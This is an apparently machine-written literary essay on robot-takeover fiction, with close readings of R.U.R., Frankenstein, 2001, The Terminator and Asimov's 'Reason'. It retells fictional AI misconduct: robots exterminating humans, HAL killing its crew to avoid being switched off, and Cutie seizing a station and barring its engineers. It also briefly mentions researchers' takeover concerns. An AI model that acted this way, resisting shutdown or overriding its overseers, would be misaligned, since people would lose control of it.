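# Science-fiction stories in which robots invite humans to join them, and their influence on public views of AI

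## What the story is and which stories only resemble it

In a recurring science-fiction plot, robots turn on their makers and seize control, or try to. They tell humans that humanity is weak or no longer needed, and one of them offers a human a place on the winning side.

Most of these parts are as old as the word "robot". In *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the Czech playwright Karel Čapek took the word from *robota*, Czech for forced labour, and gave it to a race of artificial workers who wipe out nearly all of humanity. He wrote the play in 1920 and it opened in Prague early the next year, according to Seton Hill University's online guide to the play. Čapek's robots have skin, nerves and livers, while most later ones are made of metal and electronics. Both count, because a robot is any artificial worker or agent, whatever its material.

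Roslynn Haynes, who studies how writers portray scientists, writes that film-makers developed a recurrent scenario in which a master race of highly intelligent robots sets out to take over and destroy the human race. Her account appears in Literary Hub's *It's Been 100 Years and the Robots Still Haven't Taken Over*, an extract from her 2017 book *From Madman to Crime Fighter*. Her examples include the Italian silent film *The Mechanical Man* (1921), *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and the Daleks and Cybermen of the British television series *Doctor Who*. The robots in this scenario need not want human company, and stories in which robots invite humans to join them are a narrower category.

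### Takeover, invitation, argument

A takeover story is a story in which machines seize control from humans or try to. The takeover doesn't have to be violent. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots take over by protecting people so thoroughly that people are no longer allowed to do anything. The takeover doesn't have to succeed either, and in films it rarely does, because Hollywood prefers endings in which the humans win.

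In a takeover story, an invitation is a machine's offer of a place on its side that a human can accept or refuse. Near the end of Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, the robots spare one builder because he works with his hands, as they do, and then order him to build for them, which is closer to conscription than to recruitment. A demand that all of humanity submit is not an invitation either, because surrender does not put anyone on the machines' side.

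A human who accepts the invitation can join the machines by conversion, which means becoming one of them in body or mind, or by changing sides, which means becoming their ally while remaining human. A traitor changes sides in the original television series *Battlestar Galactica* (1978), and his treason nearly wipes out humanity. Someone who changes sides must consider whether the machines will keep their word once they have won, while someone who accepts conversion must consider whether they will still be the same person afterwards.

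The machine must also make an argument, which can take three forms. The argument from superiority is that machines should rule because they are stronger, more skilled or more intelligent. The argument from superfluity is that humans have lost their place because machines now do all the useful work. The argument from shared grievance is friendlier and holds that machines and humans should unite because the same makers or owners wrong them both.

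These arguments are hard to combine. If machines are superior or humans are unnecessary, humans have a reason to give way, but the machine has no reason to want a human along. The writer therefore usually has to supply a motive, such as a gap in the machine's knowledge, a need for a spy, or fondness for a particular person. Shared grievance comes with its own motive, since allies are useful against a common enemy, but a machine that relies on it has to limit its contempt for humans.

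How persuasive the robots' invitation is depends on who made them. In the most common version, humankind as a whole made the machines, and a human who joins them turns against the species. In other stories, the maker is a company. A firm with managers and shareholders manufactures Čapek's robots, and Cyberdyne Systems builds Skynet, the hostile AI in *The Terminator*. The appeal to shared grievance is strongest in these stories, because a worker who has lost his job to the company's products could tell himself that he was leaving an employer without betraying anyone.

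The robots' makers can also be aliens, which changes what it means to join the robots. In the 1978 *Battlestar Galactica*, the robots, called Cylons, are the machine soldiers of an extinct reptilian people. A human who deals with them is siding with a foreign power in wartime, one that has no grievance against humans as its makers. In the 2003 remake, the Cylons are former servants of humanity, closer to escaped slaves, so joining them means taking a view on whether their grievance is justified.

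### The test and three near misses

Three questions separate the full plot from its relatives:

1. Do machines seize control from humans, or try to?
2. Does a machine offer at least one human a place on its side?
3. Does a machine argue that humans are weak or unnecessary?

A story has the full plot only if all three answers are yes. The takeover has to be the machines' own. In *The Mechanical Man*, as Haynes retells it, a criminal gang gets hold of a remote-controlled robot and commits crimes with it, so the villains are the humans at the controls. Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* (1927) is a harder case because its robot has human followers, which most fictional robots lack. Built in the likeness of a woman named Maria, it leads the workers of a future city towards ruin. But Haynes describes it as a machine programmed to destroy those workers, and the hatred behind it belongs to Rotwang, the scientist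 who built it, so the robot has no side of its own for anyone to join.

A machine that appeals only to a shared grievance makes no case against humans as such, so the answer to the third question is no for its story. Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) shows why that answer is sensible. A computer called Mike helps prisoners on the Moon win their freedom, and the story is about a human revolution with a very capable ally.

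The oldest story that only resembles this one is Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus* (1818). Victor Frankenstein makes a living being and then cannot bear the sight of him. The creature has good reason to rise up against humans. When he pulls a drowning girl out of a river, a man who comes upon them shoots him, and he vows "eternal hatred and vengeance to all mankind". But he is alone, and he wants to get away from humans. He asks Victor to make him a mate and promises that the two of them will go to the wilds of South America, where no human will see them again.

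Victor agrees and starts work, but then considers that the two creatures might have children. He imagines "a race of devils" whose spread might endanger humankind's existence, and he tears the half-finished female to pieces while the creature watches through the window. Victor only imagines this takeover, but it is the reason he gives himself for breaking his promise, which leads to the murders that follow.

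Something like recruitment does occur in *Frankenstein*. The creature meets a small boy and reasons that a child so young cannot yet have learned to be horrified by ugliness, so he might carry the boy off and raise him as his "companion and friend". The boy screams and threatens him with his father, whose name is Frankenstein, and the creature strangles him. This is an abduction motivated by loneliness, and there is no machine side for the boy to join.

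In *Frankenstein*, the creature mostly asks to join humans, whereas in the later stories robots invite humans to join them. He tells Victor that if any human would live with him in kindness, he would repay it with every benefit he could give, but humans reject him. He also doesn't argue that people are feeble or obsolete. After Victor breaks his promise, the creature tells him, "You are my creator, but I am your master", though this is one strong individual threatening one man. He complains that humans have been cruel to him, which is hardly a grievance he shares with them.

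Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) features a machine rather than a creature of flesh. HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship on a long mission, becomes erratic, possibly under the strain of keeping secrets from the crew. It concludes that their willingness to switch it off endangers the mission, and it kills all of them except the ship's commander, who shuts it down.

*2001: A Space Odyssey* resembles the story but has no invitation. HAL takes the ship from the people aboard, which could count as a small takeover, but it doesn't try to control anything beyond the ship, and it kills for the sake of a task that humans gave it. There are no other machines for an astronaut to join, and HAL never tries to win one crew member over against the rest. If HAL had taken an astronaut aside and argued that the mission would go better under its command, with him carrying out its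 orders, the film would contain the full plot on a small scale. HAL does show a little of the attitude the plot needs when it blames an apparent fault on human error, but it does so to defend its own record and never uses this to argue that it should be in charge.

James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) is the most important of the stories that only resemble this one, because its machines take over completely and so many people know the film. Skynet gains intelligence and starts a nuclear war. Its machines then drive the survivors "to the brink of extermination in Nazi-style death camps", in the words of Booker Horror's *The Terminator (Director James Cameron, 1984)*. By 2029 a human resistance is about to win, so Skynet sends a cyborg back to 1984 to kill Sarah Connor, a waitress whose future son will lead the resistance.

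The machines in *The Terminator* do not invite humans to join them. Kyle Reese, the soldier who travels back in time to protect Sarah, tells her of the cyborg hunting her, "It can't be bargained with. It can't be reasoned with" (quoted in Filmsite's *Greatest Film Scenes*). Humans cannot talk the machine out of killing, and the machine itself hardly talks. Arnold Schwarzenegger, who plays it, has 17 lines and fewer than 100 words. When it does use speech cleverly, it mimics a human voice on the telephone to trick Sarah into revealing where she is. The cyborg says too little to make a case against humanity, and Skynet, which is about to lose the war, would have trouble arguing that machines are superior.

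The cyborg was a machine from the start, and the living human tissue over its armoured body is a disguise. It may look like a case of conversion, but no human has been converted.

| Story | Do machines seize control, or try to? | Does a machine offer a human a place? | Does a machine argue that humans are weak or unnecessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frankenstein* (1818) | No. One creature wants a mate, then revenge | No. He tries to carry off a child as a companion | No. He complains of human cruelty |
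| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | Only aboard one ship | No | Barely. HAL blames human error for a fault |
| *The Terminator* (1984) | Yes, across the world | No | No |

### Why findings about takeover stories may not carry over

Every story with the full plot is a takeover story, but many takeover stories have only part of it. The distinction matters because *The Terminator*, the best-known takeover story, lacks the full plot. The film earned about $78 million on a budget of $6.4 million and led to sequels, a television series, comics, novels and games. When a survey or essay mentions films about rebellious machines, many readers probably picture Schwarzenegger's character, a machine that makes humans no offer and does not explain itself.

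Haynes's list has the same limit. It shows how common the takeover is in these stories, but to learn how common the invitation is, someone would have to check each title for that scene.

The missing parts could well change what an audience takes away. In a 1990 survey of science-fiction terms, the Polish literary scholar Antoni Smuszkiewicz compared stories of robot uprisings to horror fiction, since a disruption to a stable world destroys the characters' trust in their technology, and the reader's too. The comparison fits *The Terminator* well. The danger comes from outside, it is the same for everyone, and the only sensible response is to fight or run. Once a machine makes an offer, some of the danger comes from other humans, because characters have to wonder who among them has accepted or would accept. The audience may also find itself thinking that the machine has a point, which is an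 unusual reaction to a monster in a horror film.

So a study that found people more afraid of AI after watching *The Terminator* would be evidence about fear of a powerful, hostile machine. It could not show that a robot's argument had convinced anyone, because the film has no such argument, or how an audience responds to a human who defects. The films also differ from the takeover that some AI researchers warn about, which they picture as a by-product of a machine's own goals, with no malice towards humans and no need to recruit any.

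Some findings should still apply to stories with an invitation. If an effect depends only on the image of powerful machines that mean harm, these stories contain that image too, and there is no obvious reason for the effect to vanish. Findings about persuasion, sympathy for the machines, or distrust of other people need more care, because for these it matters whether the film or story studied included an invitation.

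## R.U.R. and the robots' case against humanity

### Butler's machines

The idea that machines might replace humans as the leading species is older than Čapek's robots. Samuel Butler, an Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, proposed it in "Darwin among the Machines", a letter published in the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* in June 1863. He applied the theory in Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, to machinery, though not entirely seriously. He wrote that a pocket watch descends from the clumsy clocks of the thirteenth century much as a species descends from its ancestors. Humans do the selecting, and they keep choosing machines that are more powerful and better at regulating themselves. Butler predicted that self-regulation would in time do for machines what intellect has done for people, and concluded that "we are ourselves creating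 our own successors".

Butler thought humans would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man" rather than be exterminated, and that they might even be better off. The machines would have reason to be kind because they would need people to breed, feed and repair them. He then called for a war to the death in which people would destroy every machine of every sort. His 1863 text therefore already contains an order to exterminate, but one given by humans against machines.

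Butler returned to the subject in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). Its narrator reaches a hidden country that has destroyed its modern machines, and his pocket watch gets him into trouble there. He translates a treatise by a professor who, centuries earlier, had persuaded the inhabitants that machines would supplant them. The professor argues that machines may have as little consciousness as a mollusc now, but they are developing far faster than animals. He says machines can reproduce even though they need human help, just as red clover reproduces with the help of the bumblebee. Machines, he writes, "serve that they may rule". People benefit from every improvement and would suffer if they gave machines up, so they cannot simply stop building them.

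A rival writer in *Erewhon* answers that machines are only extra limbs that people keep outside their bodies, but he loses the argument. After a civil war that kills half the population, the victors break up every machine invented in the previous 271 years.

No machine speaks in either text. Humans work out for themselves that they are becoming inferior, both sides in the war are human, and the machines offer people only convenience.

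### The managers speak first

Čapek's robots can talk, and eventually argue their own case. Seton Hill University's guide credits their name to his brother Josef. Karel said in a Czech newspaper in 1933 that he had considered calling the creatures *laboři*, from the Latin for work, but found the word bookish. By his account, Josef mumbled through the paintbrush in his mouth that he should call them robots. The word implies forced labour, but American readers could easily miss this because the publisher of the 1923 acting edition defined "robot" simply as "worker".

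Čapek's play opens in the office of a factory on a remote island, where Harry Domin, the general manager, explains the product to a visitor called Helena Glory. Old Rossum, who discovered the artificial living matter, wanted to copy a human being organ by organ to prove that God was unnecessary. Young Rossum, an engineer, asked what a worker could do without. According to Domin, the best worker is the cheapest one, so young Rossum left out everything that did not help with the work, such as feeling happy, playing the piano or liking walks. In the English version by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair, Domin says that young Rossum "rejected man and made the Robot".

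The other managers agree with him. Fabry, the chief engineer, tells Helena that one robot replaces two and a half workmen and that the human machine "had to be removed sooner or later". He considers childhood a waste of time. Busman, who runs the commercial side, says a robot costs 150 dollars with its clothes, down from ten thousand fifteen years before, and about three-quarters of a cent an hour to run, so factories that do not buy robots will go under. Alquist, the head of construction, points out that this will put every worker in the world out of a job. Domin accepts that, but says that within ten years goods will cost almost nothing, poverty will end, and people will live only to perfect themselves.

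The managers are the first to make the robots' two main arguments, that robots are better than people and that no work needs a person any more. The managers are delighted by this, because they assume that whoever does no work will be in charge.

### Helena's offers to the robots

The first recruiter in the play is Helena, a human who tries to recruit robots on behalf of the Humanity League, which wants to liberate them. She begins with Domin's typist, Sulla, whom she mistakes for a human girl. When Domin proposes having Sulla cut open to prove that she is a robot, Helena takes Sulla's hand and tells her not to put up with such treatment. Sulla answers that she is a robot and would let them do it.

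Helena then mistakes the managers for robots, calls them brothers and promises them the help of the League's two hundred thousand members. After she learns of her mistake, Domin tells her that missionaries and anarchists arrive on every ship and that he lets them all preach to the robots. The robots remember every word, but it makes no difference to them because at this stage they have no wishes.

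Ten years later the robots revolt, and Helena is partly responsible. She has married Domin and stayed on the island, and she has persuaded Dr. Gall, the head of research, to secretly alter a few hundred robots. She hoped that robots a little more like people would understand people and so could not hate them. When Domin finds out, he replies that nobody can hate man more than man.

Helena has put Radius, one of the altered robots, in charge of the library so that he can read everything. He has smashed some statues in a fit, and robots who have fits are sent to the stamping mill to be destroyed. Helena sends for him to find out why he did it. He says he won't work for humans because they are not as strong or as skilful as robots. "You only give orders," he tells her. "You do nothing but talk." When she replies that somebody has to give orders, he says he doesn't want a master, because he knows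 everything for himself.

Up to this point Radius has been asking to be free, and Helena offers him something close to that. She had wanted him to show the world that robots are the equals of humans, and she is sure the managers would put him in charge of many robots as their teacher. He refuses because he wants "to be master over people", but he gives no reason why strength or skill should entitle him to that. The scene reverses the roles in the invitation, with a human offering a robot a high position in the human order.

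Gall examines Radius, sticks a needle in his hand and finds that his heart flutters like a human one. Helena then asks Gall why people have stopped having children. He does not really know, but he says that so many robots are being made that people are becoming superfluous, and it is almost as if nature had taken offence. He never explains how a surplus of labour could make people sterile, so this is closer to a fable than a forecast. The politics are more realistic. Universities petition for fewer robots, shareholders refuse, governments want more for their armies, and nobody dares to propose stopping altogether, because the public would stone anyone who did. People find it too convenient to have robots do the work, which is much the trap that Butler's professor described.

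### An appeal to robots only

News of a revolt has already reached the island. Robots in the French port of Havre have founded an organisation and issued an appeal to robots everywhere. When the mail ship arrives exactly on time, the managers celebrate, then discover that it carries only bales of leaflets.

The robots' leaflet is addressed to "Robots throughout the world". In it they proclaim man an enemy and an outlaw, claim to be more highly developed, stronger and more intelligent than he is, and call him their parasite. They order other robots to kill all mankind, preserve the factories, railways, mines and raw materials, and then go back to work. Domin asks who taught them such phrases. Much of the language could have come from his own office, where his colleagues have compared humans unfavourably with robots for years. The rest recalls the socialist movement, which called on the workers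 of the world to unite and accused owners of living off other people's labour, an accusation the robots extend to all humans.

By calling humans parasites, the robots accuse them of taking something as well as being unnecessary. Robots could ignore people who were merely unnecessary, but this accusation gives them a reason to kill.

The leaflet contains no message for humans, and Helena sees a copy only because robots in the kitchen have one. An invitation to join the robots would make little sense, because they already outnumber people by a thousand to one and hold the firearms, railways and ships. Nobody would be likely to accept one either, because the humans with the strongest grievance against the company had been the robots' first enemies. Some years earlier, workers in America had revolted against the robots and smashed them, and people had then armed the robots to put the workers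 down.

Shortly before he sees the leaflet, while he still believes the revolt is over, Domin tells Helena how he plans to prevent another. He wants to replace the universal robot with "National Robots", made in a separate factory in each country, with different colours and languages. He would stir up misunderstandings until every robot hated those from every other factory, giving robots the divisions that humans have.

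### Busman's price and Alquist's hands

With robots surrounding the house, Busman proposes the next offer, which is to sell them old Rossum's manuscript in return for safe passage by ship. The robots cannot manufacture more of themselves without it. All the managers vote to sell except Alquist, who leaves the decision to God. Busman also suggests that once they are aboard, Domin could cheat the robots by turning the ship's guns on the factory and destroying the secret, but Domin insists on an honest sale.

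The bargain never reaches the robots because Helena burned the manuscript that morning, hoping to close the factory so that people would have children again. Busman then takes half a billion in banknotes and cheques out to Radius, the robots' leader, but dies when he touches a fence that his colleagues have electrified, so the robots neither accept nor refuse. Busman bargains for his life with the winning side, as a human in such a story might be expected to, but he offers money, and nothing in the play suggests that the robots want any.

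The robots storm the house and kill everyone except Alquist, whom Radius spares because "He works with his hands like the Robots." This follows from the leaflet, since a man who lays bricks is not guilty if the crime of humans is living off others. But the robots never ask Alquist which side he is on. He is the manager who has opposed robots from the start, and he prays to God to destroy Domin's work and "deliver us from the Robots". He did not shoot at the attackers because he did not want to kill, and he asks them to kill him.

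Here Čapek comes closest to having a robot appeal to a human through a shared grievance, but Radius never makes the appeal. Alquist had told Domin an hour earlier that the shareholders' dividends were the ruin of mankind, and a robot who wanted an ally could have started from that complaint. Radius notices that Alquist is a fellow worker but orders him to build for the robots and serve them.

### What the robots want from the last man

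The epilogue takes place a year later. The robots have dug up a billion tons of coal and run nine million spindles day and night, and they no longer have room for the goods they have made. They meant the goods for future generations of robots, but when they try to manufacture new robots, their machines turn out only shapeless lumps. Eight million robots have died in the past year, and within twenty years there will be none left.

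A committee led by Radius orders Alquist, on behalf of the robot governments, to hand over Rossum's formula, then offers to buy it. "Name your price," Radius says. "We will give you the earth." The robots let Alquist set his own conditions, and he asks only that they find him some human beings. They have already searched the whole world with ships and expeditions. Alquist could not sell them the formula anyway, because he is a builder and never knew it.

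The robots killed the humans as useless, but they now cannot survive without what humans knew, so their argument has collapsed. In Štěpán Šimek's translation for MIT Press, quoted in a review in Issues in Science and Technology, Alquist asks them, "What, is a human of use to you now?" The robots spared Alquist because they respected manual work, and they killed the people who might have helped them. According to the publisher's summary in the 1923 acting edition, they should have spared the company's physicist.

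The robots' defence of the massacre has also changed. Radius still says that robots had learnt everything and could do everything, but when Alquist presses him, he adds that slaughter and domination are necessary "if you would be human beings", and tells him to read history. The robots, who justified the killing in their leaflet by calling people inferior, now say they were imitating humans.

Radius's offer is a real one, since Alquist could accept or refuse it, but it differs from the invitation in later stories. Radius offers payment for a secret, not a place among the robots, and he makes the offer after the takeover, to the only human left, who has no other side to leave. In the first attack, the robots had given Alquist a place without an offer. Robots seize control and argue that humans are weak and useless, so the play clearly has two of the three elements that define the full plot.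 The third, the offer of a place on the robots' side, exists only in pieces. The robots recognise one human as being like them, need something only a human could know, and are willing to pay for it. A later writer needed only to combine these pieces and set the scene while there were still other humans to betray.

### What the translators changed

Most English-speaking audiences met the play in a version that differs a good deal from Čapek's original. According to Seton Hill University's guide, Selver combined two robot characters into one and considerably toned down the ending. Kinyon (1999), in *The Phenomenology of Robots*, calls the loss of one of them, Damon, unfortunate because she considers him central to the play's philosophical themes.

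It may be unfair to blame Selver for all of this. The scholar Robert Philmus, quoted in the class blog post *RUR* (2013), argued that neither the American nor the British edition with Selver's name on it represents his original work, and called the result "translation by committee". *Variant Editions of R.U.R. in Translation* (2022), from the online literary journal Blackbird, reports a third text. The journal's editors also think that the acting edition crediting both Selver and Playfair is an adaptation of Selver's translation.

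David Wyllie's later translation of Čapek's *R.U.R* (1921) restores Damon and much else. These are the differences that affect the robots' argument and their offers:

| Moment | Selver and Playfair | Wyllie |
|---|---|---|
| Radius's charge against humans | They are not as strong or as skilful as robots | They are not like robots and cannot work like them |
| Helena's offer to Radius | He would teach and lead other robots | The same, and he would be "just like us", with nobody giving him orders |
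| Busman's trick | Sell the secret, then shell the factory | Sell only part of the manuscript |
| Radius's decision about Alquist | He spares him at once | He orders his death, looks at him, then spares him |
| The offer in the epilogue | Radius promises him the earth | Damon says, "We will pay you anything" |
| The robots on the humans they killed | A lesson from history in slaughter | The same lesson, but also "our fathers" |
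| The experiment on a live robot | Radius lies down and Alquist cannot begin | Alquist cuts Damon open and breaks off in horror |
| The last lines | Alquist calls two robots in love Adam and Eve | He also reads from Genesis and declares that life will not perish |

Damon also matters to the plot. In Wyllie's text, Gall mentions that Damon was the best of the altered robots and that a firm bought him in Le Havre, where the first robot union starts. Čapek never states the connection, but it suggests an answer to Domin's question about who taught the robots their phrases, and it makes Helena, despite her good intentions, more directly responsible for the revolt. Readers of the older version, which omits Damon, cannot make this connection.

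The robots who plead with Alquist are also more sympathetic in Wyllie's version. They say that they have gained a soul through pain and horror, and that the thoughts that come to them, which are not their own, are the voices of the humans they killed. They ask to inherit what people left behind. They also threaten him with death, but their appeal to kinship is closer to an invitation than the bare promise of payment in the older version. The direction is odd, though, because the robots are asking to join the human family after destroying it.

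Wyllie's translation is not a fully reliable guide to the Czech. His Helena asks whether there has been "a fax", which nobody in 1920 could have said, so his exact wording is weaker evidence than the scenes and characters he includes. The two versions agree on the main points relevant here. In both, Radius wants to rule people, the robots call man a parasite, and they spare Alquist because of his trade.

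### What Čapek meant and what his first audiences saw

An amateur company in Hradec Králové staged the play on 2 January 1921, a few weeks before its official premiere in Prague. Within two years translators had put it into some thirty languages. The Theatre Guild gave the American premiere at the Garrick Theatre in New York on 9 October 1922, using Selver's version, as Čejková notes in *The upcoming book "R.U.R. and the Vision of Artificial Life"* (2023).

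Audiences of the time would have recognised the play's subjects of war, revolution and factory production. The First World War had ended a little over two years before the Prague premiere, and in the play Gall calls it criminal of old Europe to have taught the robots to fight. The Bolsheviks had taken power in Russia in 1917, and the play has a workers' international that kills the managers. Young Rossum reduces a worker to the motions that production requires, and in Wyllie's translation Domin compares assembling robots to making a car.

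It is harder to establish how far audiences saw the play in those terms. American reviews were mixed, according to Blackbird, and reviewers gave Čapek's country as Hungary or Russia, which prompted a comment headed "Russians at Large". That suggests at least some of them had revolution in mind. The *New York Times* headed its review "A Czechoslovak Frankenstein", which puts the play in an older tradition of stories about a creator and his creature. The publisher of the acting edition sold it as "A Fantastic Melodrama", and the summary printed at the front praises the siege and ends with nature winning out. So some people took the play as a warning about labour or war, and others as a monster story with a happy ending.

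George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton took part in a public discussion of the play in London. Čapek thought they and other critics had paid too much attention to the robots. He replied in the *Saturday Review* in July 1923 that "as the author I was much more interested in men than in Robots". He also described the play as a comedy, partly of science and partly of truth. The comedy of science is that people invent something to serve them and then cannot stop producing it, and he noted that the robots sell because they are useful in war. The comedy of truth is that everyone in the quarrel has a point. Domin is right that technology frees people from drudgery, Alquist is right that it demoralises them, Busman is right that only industry can supply modern needs, and Helena is right to be afraid. Čapek added that the robots who revolt against all these idealists appear to be right too.

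Čapek wrote this after two years of other people's interpretations, so it doesn't prove what he intended in 1920. It does fit the play, in which each manager sincerely defends himself during the siege and nobody can settle who is to blame. It also means that Čapek gave the robots' case the same standing as the humans' arguments, rather than treating it as a villain's speech, and then had the robots ruin themselves by acting on it. Critics still cared mostly about the robots. *Newsweek*'s obituary reported that he considered *R.U.R.* his least interesting work, though it had brought him the most fame. By the 1940s, the American writer Isaac Asimov was writing stories in deliberate reaction to plots like it.

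Čapek returned to the theme in his 1936 novel *War with the Newts*, in which people breed intelligent salamanders as cheap underwater labour and sell them tools and explosives. The salamanders are animals, so this is not a robot story, but they make their offers before the humans are beaten. When the newts need more coastline, their leader announces by radio that they have nothing against people, proposes to buy the land they mean to flood, and asks humans to help with the demolition.

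## Robots that argue and recruit in American magazines, 1926 to 1950

*Amazing Stories* began in April 1926, less than four years after *R.U.R.* opened in New York. It was the first magazine to print only science fiction, according to a history of the field from Advent:Publishers (1964). *Astounding Stories of Super-Science* followed in January 1930 and became *Astounding Science Fiction* in 1938. Both were pulps, fiction magazines named for their cheap wood-pulp paper. Writers for the pulps often used only one or two parts of the takeover plot, perhaps because short stories have little room.

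The simplest stories had robots take over without arguing or recruiting. In Edmond Hamilton's "The Metal Giants", which the fantasy magazine *Weird Tales* ran in December 1926, a scientist builds an artificial brain, and the brain builds robots three hundred feet tall that attack the surrounding towns. Force decides the outcome of such a story, and the reader only has to hope that someone stops the machines. *Weird Tales* ran another takeover story, S. Fowler Wright's "Automata", in 1929, and a 1940 magazine cover still advertised a "Robot Peril".

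### An offer without a takeover

Neil R. Jones's *The Jameson Satellite*, published in *Amazing Stories* in July 1931, includes an invitation to join but no takeover.

In Jones's story, a dying professor named Jameson arranges for his nephew to launch his body into orbit, where the cold will preserve it. Forty million years later, long after humanity has died out, a ship from the planet Zor picks up the rocket. The crew, the Zoromes, were once flesh and blood but moved their brains into metal bodies, each a cube with four jointed legs, six tentacles and a ring of eyes. In the several hundred thousand years since, they have had no births and few deaths. Jones calls them machine men, though they are not robots in the strict sense because each has a living brain.

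One of the Zoromes offers to find out the dead man's story, so he revives Jameson's brain and puts it into a spare machine. Jameson wakes up with tentacles instead of arms, and the leader of the expedition, 25X-987, explains that they threw away the rest of his body.

The invitation comes only after Jameson's conversion, when he has walked on the dead Earth and begun to wonder whether he wants to travel with the Zoromes. 25X-987 reads his thoughts and tells him that he may stay behind alone, saying, "It is your privilege if you really want it so." Overcome by loneliness, Jameson climbs a cliff to jump off head first, the only way he can still die. The Zorome doesn't hold him back. He asks why Jameson wants to jump, says that the dying world has a morbid grip on his imagination, and describes other worlds that are new and beautiful. Then he asks, "Will you come?" Jameson backs away from the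 edge and says that he will.

25X-987 is an unusually considerate recruiter who never says that humans are weak. The Zoromes gave up their old bodies to escape illness and death, and a human could take that as a claim that machines are better. But they say the same about themselves, and they don't conclude that anybody should rule anybody else. They offer endless life, company and travel.

Jameson is less free to refuse than he seems. Earlier that day he fell into an extinct volcano, broke his metal legs and realised that he might lie there for ever, since his new body could not starve. If he doesn't join the Zoromes, he must live alone on a dead planet or kill himself, and they put him in that position by reviving him. But he betrays nobody by accepting, because no other humans are left.

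Jones has no doubt that Jameson is still the same person. Jameson keeps his memories, is delighted that his rocket worked, and lectures the Zoromes on the history of the Earth for four days, thinking only half a day has passed. Jones clearly wants the reader to approve of Jameson's choice, and he went on to write a series about Jameson's travels with the Zoromes. The title of a later appreciation in Black Gate, *Professor Jameson's Space Adventures, or Zoromes Make the Happiest Cyborgs*, gives a fair idea of the tone. Many later conversion stories present the same operation as horrifying.

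### QT-1's proof that humans did not make it

Isaac Asimov's "Reason" has both a takeover and an argument. *Astounding* published it in April 1941, and Asimov (1950) reprinted it in *I, Robot*, possibly with changes. Two engineers, Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan, are testing a new robot, QT-1, whom they call Cutie, on a space station that beams energy to Earth and other planets. If the robot can run the station by itself, humans will need to go there only to bring spare parts. The engineers' employer therefore already plans to do without people on the station before the robot first speaks.

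Powell tells Cutie about the Earth, the stars and the three billion people on a single world. Cutie finds this implausible and spends two days working out the truth for itself. Its reasoning goes like this:

1. It exists, because it thinks. Powell groans that he has "a robot Descartes" on his hands, after the French philosopher who took his own thinking as the one thing he could not doubt.
2. Something must have caused it to exist. The engineers claim that they did, but Cutie accepts nothing on authority and wants a reason.
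3. Humans are soft and weak, get their energy by burning food inefficiently, fall into a coma at regular intervals and work badly if the temperature or air pressure changes. Cutie is made of strong metal, uses electricity with almost no waste and is always conscious.
4. No being can create another being superior to itself.
5. Therefore humans did not create Cutie.
6. Its creator must be more powerful than it is. Everyone on the station serves the energy converter, so the converter, which Cutie calls the Master, must be the creator.
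7. The Master made humans first because they were the easiest to make, then simple robots to replace them, and finally Cutie to replace the last humans.

The third step is true, and the fifth follows from the third and fourth. The main weakness is the fourth, which Cutie calls self-evident and never tests. The managers in *R.U.R.* assumed the opposite, since their business was to make workers better than themselves. The sixth step is also weak, because Cutie considers only candidates inside the station and treats being at the centre of everyone's work as a kind of power.

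The engineers now try to refute Cutie with evidence, and each time it finds another explanation:

| What the engineers point to | How Cutie explains it |
|---|---|
| Some points of light become disks in a telescope, as planets would | The instrument magnifies them so that the beams can be aimed |
| The stars stay points | No beams go to them, so they need no magnifying |
| The station's books describe the Earth | The Master wrote them for humans, whose minds need a simple story |
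| Powell and Donovan assemble a robot in front of it | They only put together parts that the Master had made |
| The beam must reach a receiver on Earth | The Master has his own purposes for the beams |

Donovan is sure that assembling a new robot will prove to Cutie that humans make robots. The new robot sits up, asks where it should start work and goes downstairs, but Cutie is still not convinced. Asimov gives Cutie a sound objection, because assembling a robot from a kit doesn't show who made the kit.

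An observation bears on a theory only in combination with other assumptions, such as that the books are honest or that telescopes show what is there, so somebody determined to keep the theory can always give up one of those assumptions instead. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination. Powell makes a rougher version of this point when he says that cold logic can prove anything "if you pick the proper postulates", and adds that he and Donovan have theirs and Cutie has its own.

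Powell gives up too easily, though. His theory predicted the electron storm and the arrival of a relief ship, while Cutie's only explained events after they had happened. This is a reason to prefer Powell's theory, although it doesn't make Cutie's false. Asimov leaves this out, perhaps because the joke depends on the two being evenly matched. *Rationalism vs. Empiricism*, a UNC Charlotte teaching page, treats the story as a contest between trusting reason and trusting experience. It also compares Cutie's attitude to American exceptionalism, in which people conclude that they should give the orders because they are better.

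### A pension for the engineers

Cutie takes over the station without convincing the engineers. It preaches to the other robots, and Donovan finds them kneeling before one of the machines, chanting, "There is no Master but the Master and QT-1 is his prophet!" They no longer obey him. When he spits on the machine, two robots carry him upstairs, and Cutie bars both men from the control room and the engine room.

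The robot recruits other robots, as the rebels did with their leaflet in Čapek's play, but not humans. It uses the argument from superfluity on Powell and Donovan, telling them that they have lost their "function", since their only reason for existing was to tend the Master and that privilege now belongs to the robot. Then it puts an arm round Powell's shoulder, says it likes them both, although they are inferior and reason badly, and promises them food, clothing and shelter for as long as they last, provided they stay out of the two rooms. "He's pensioning us off, Greg!" Donovan yells.

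Cutie's promise comes close to an invitation. Unlike most robots with a low opinion of humans, Cutie is fond of these two men, and it assures them that the Master has a humble place for them. But their only part in the new order is to be looked after, and they cannot refuse because there are guards at the door.

Cutie still partly persuades them. Donovan asks in a hushed voice whether the robot might be right. The storm could knock the beam off target and burn hundreds of square miles of the Earth, and after it ends, an exhausted Powell thinks that perhaps he really is an inferior being with a made-to-order memory. He even wishes he were, since then he would not be to blame for any damage.

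Cutie brings Powell the instrument readings as a kindness, and Powell sees that the robot has held the beam steady throughout the storm, better than he has ever seen anyone do it. Cutie doesn't understand what he means by a receiving station. It kept the dials level because it believed the Master wished it. Powell decides that the robot's beliefs don't matter as long as it can do the job, and he considers sending new robots to the station to learn the religion. He and Donovan then go home, and Cutie pities them because it believes they are going to their deaths.

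Asimov's readers know that the Earth exists, so they can't agree with Cutie's theology. Asimov Reviews reads the story as a vicious but accurate satire of religion. But the robot wins the practical argument, as Powell comes to accept that it runs the station better than he could and that he isn't needed there.

### The Three Laws and the complaint behind them

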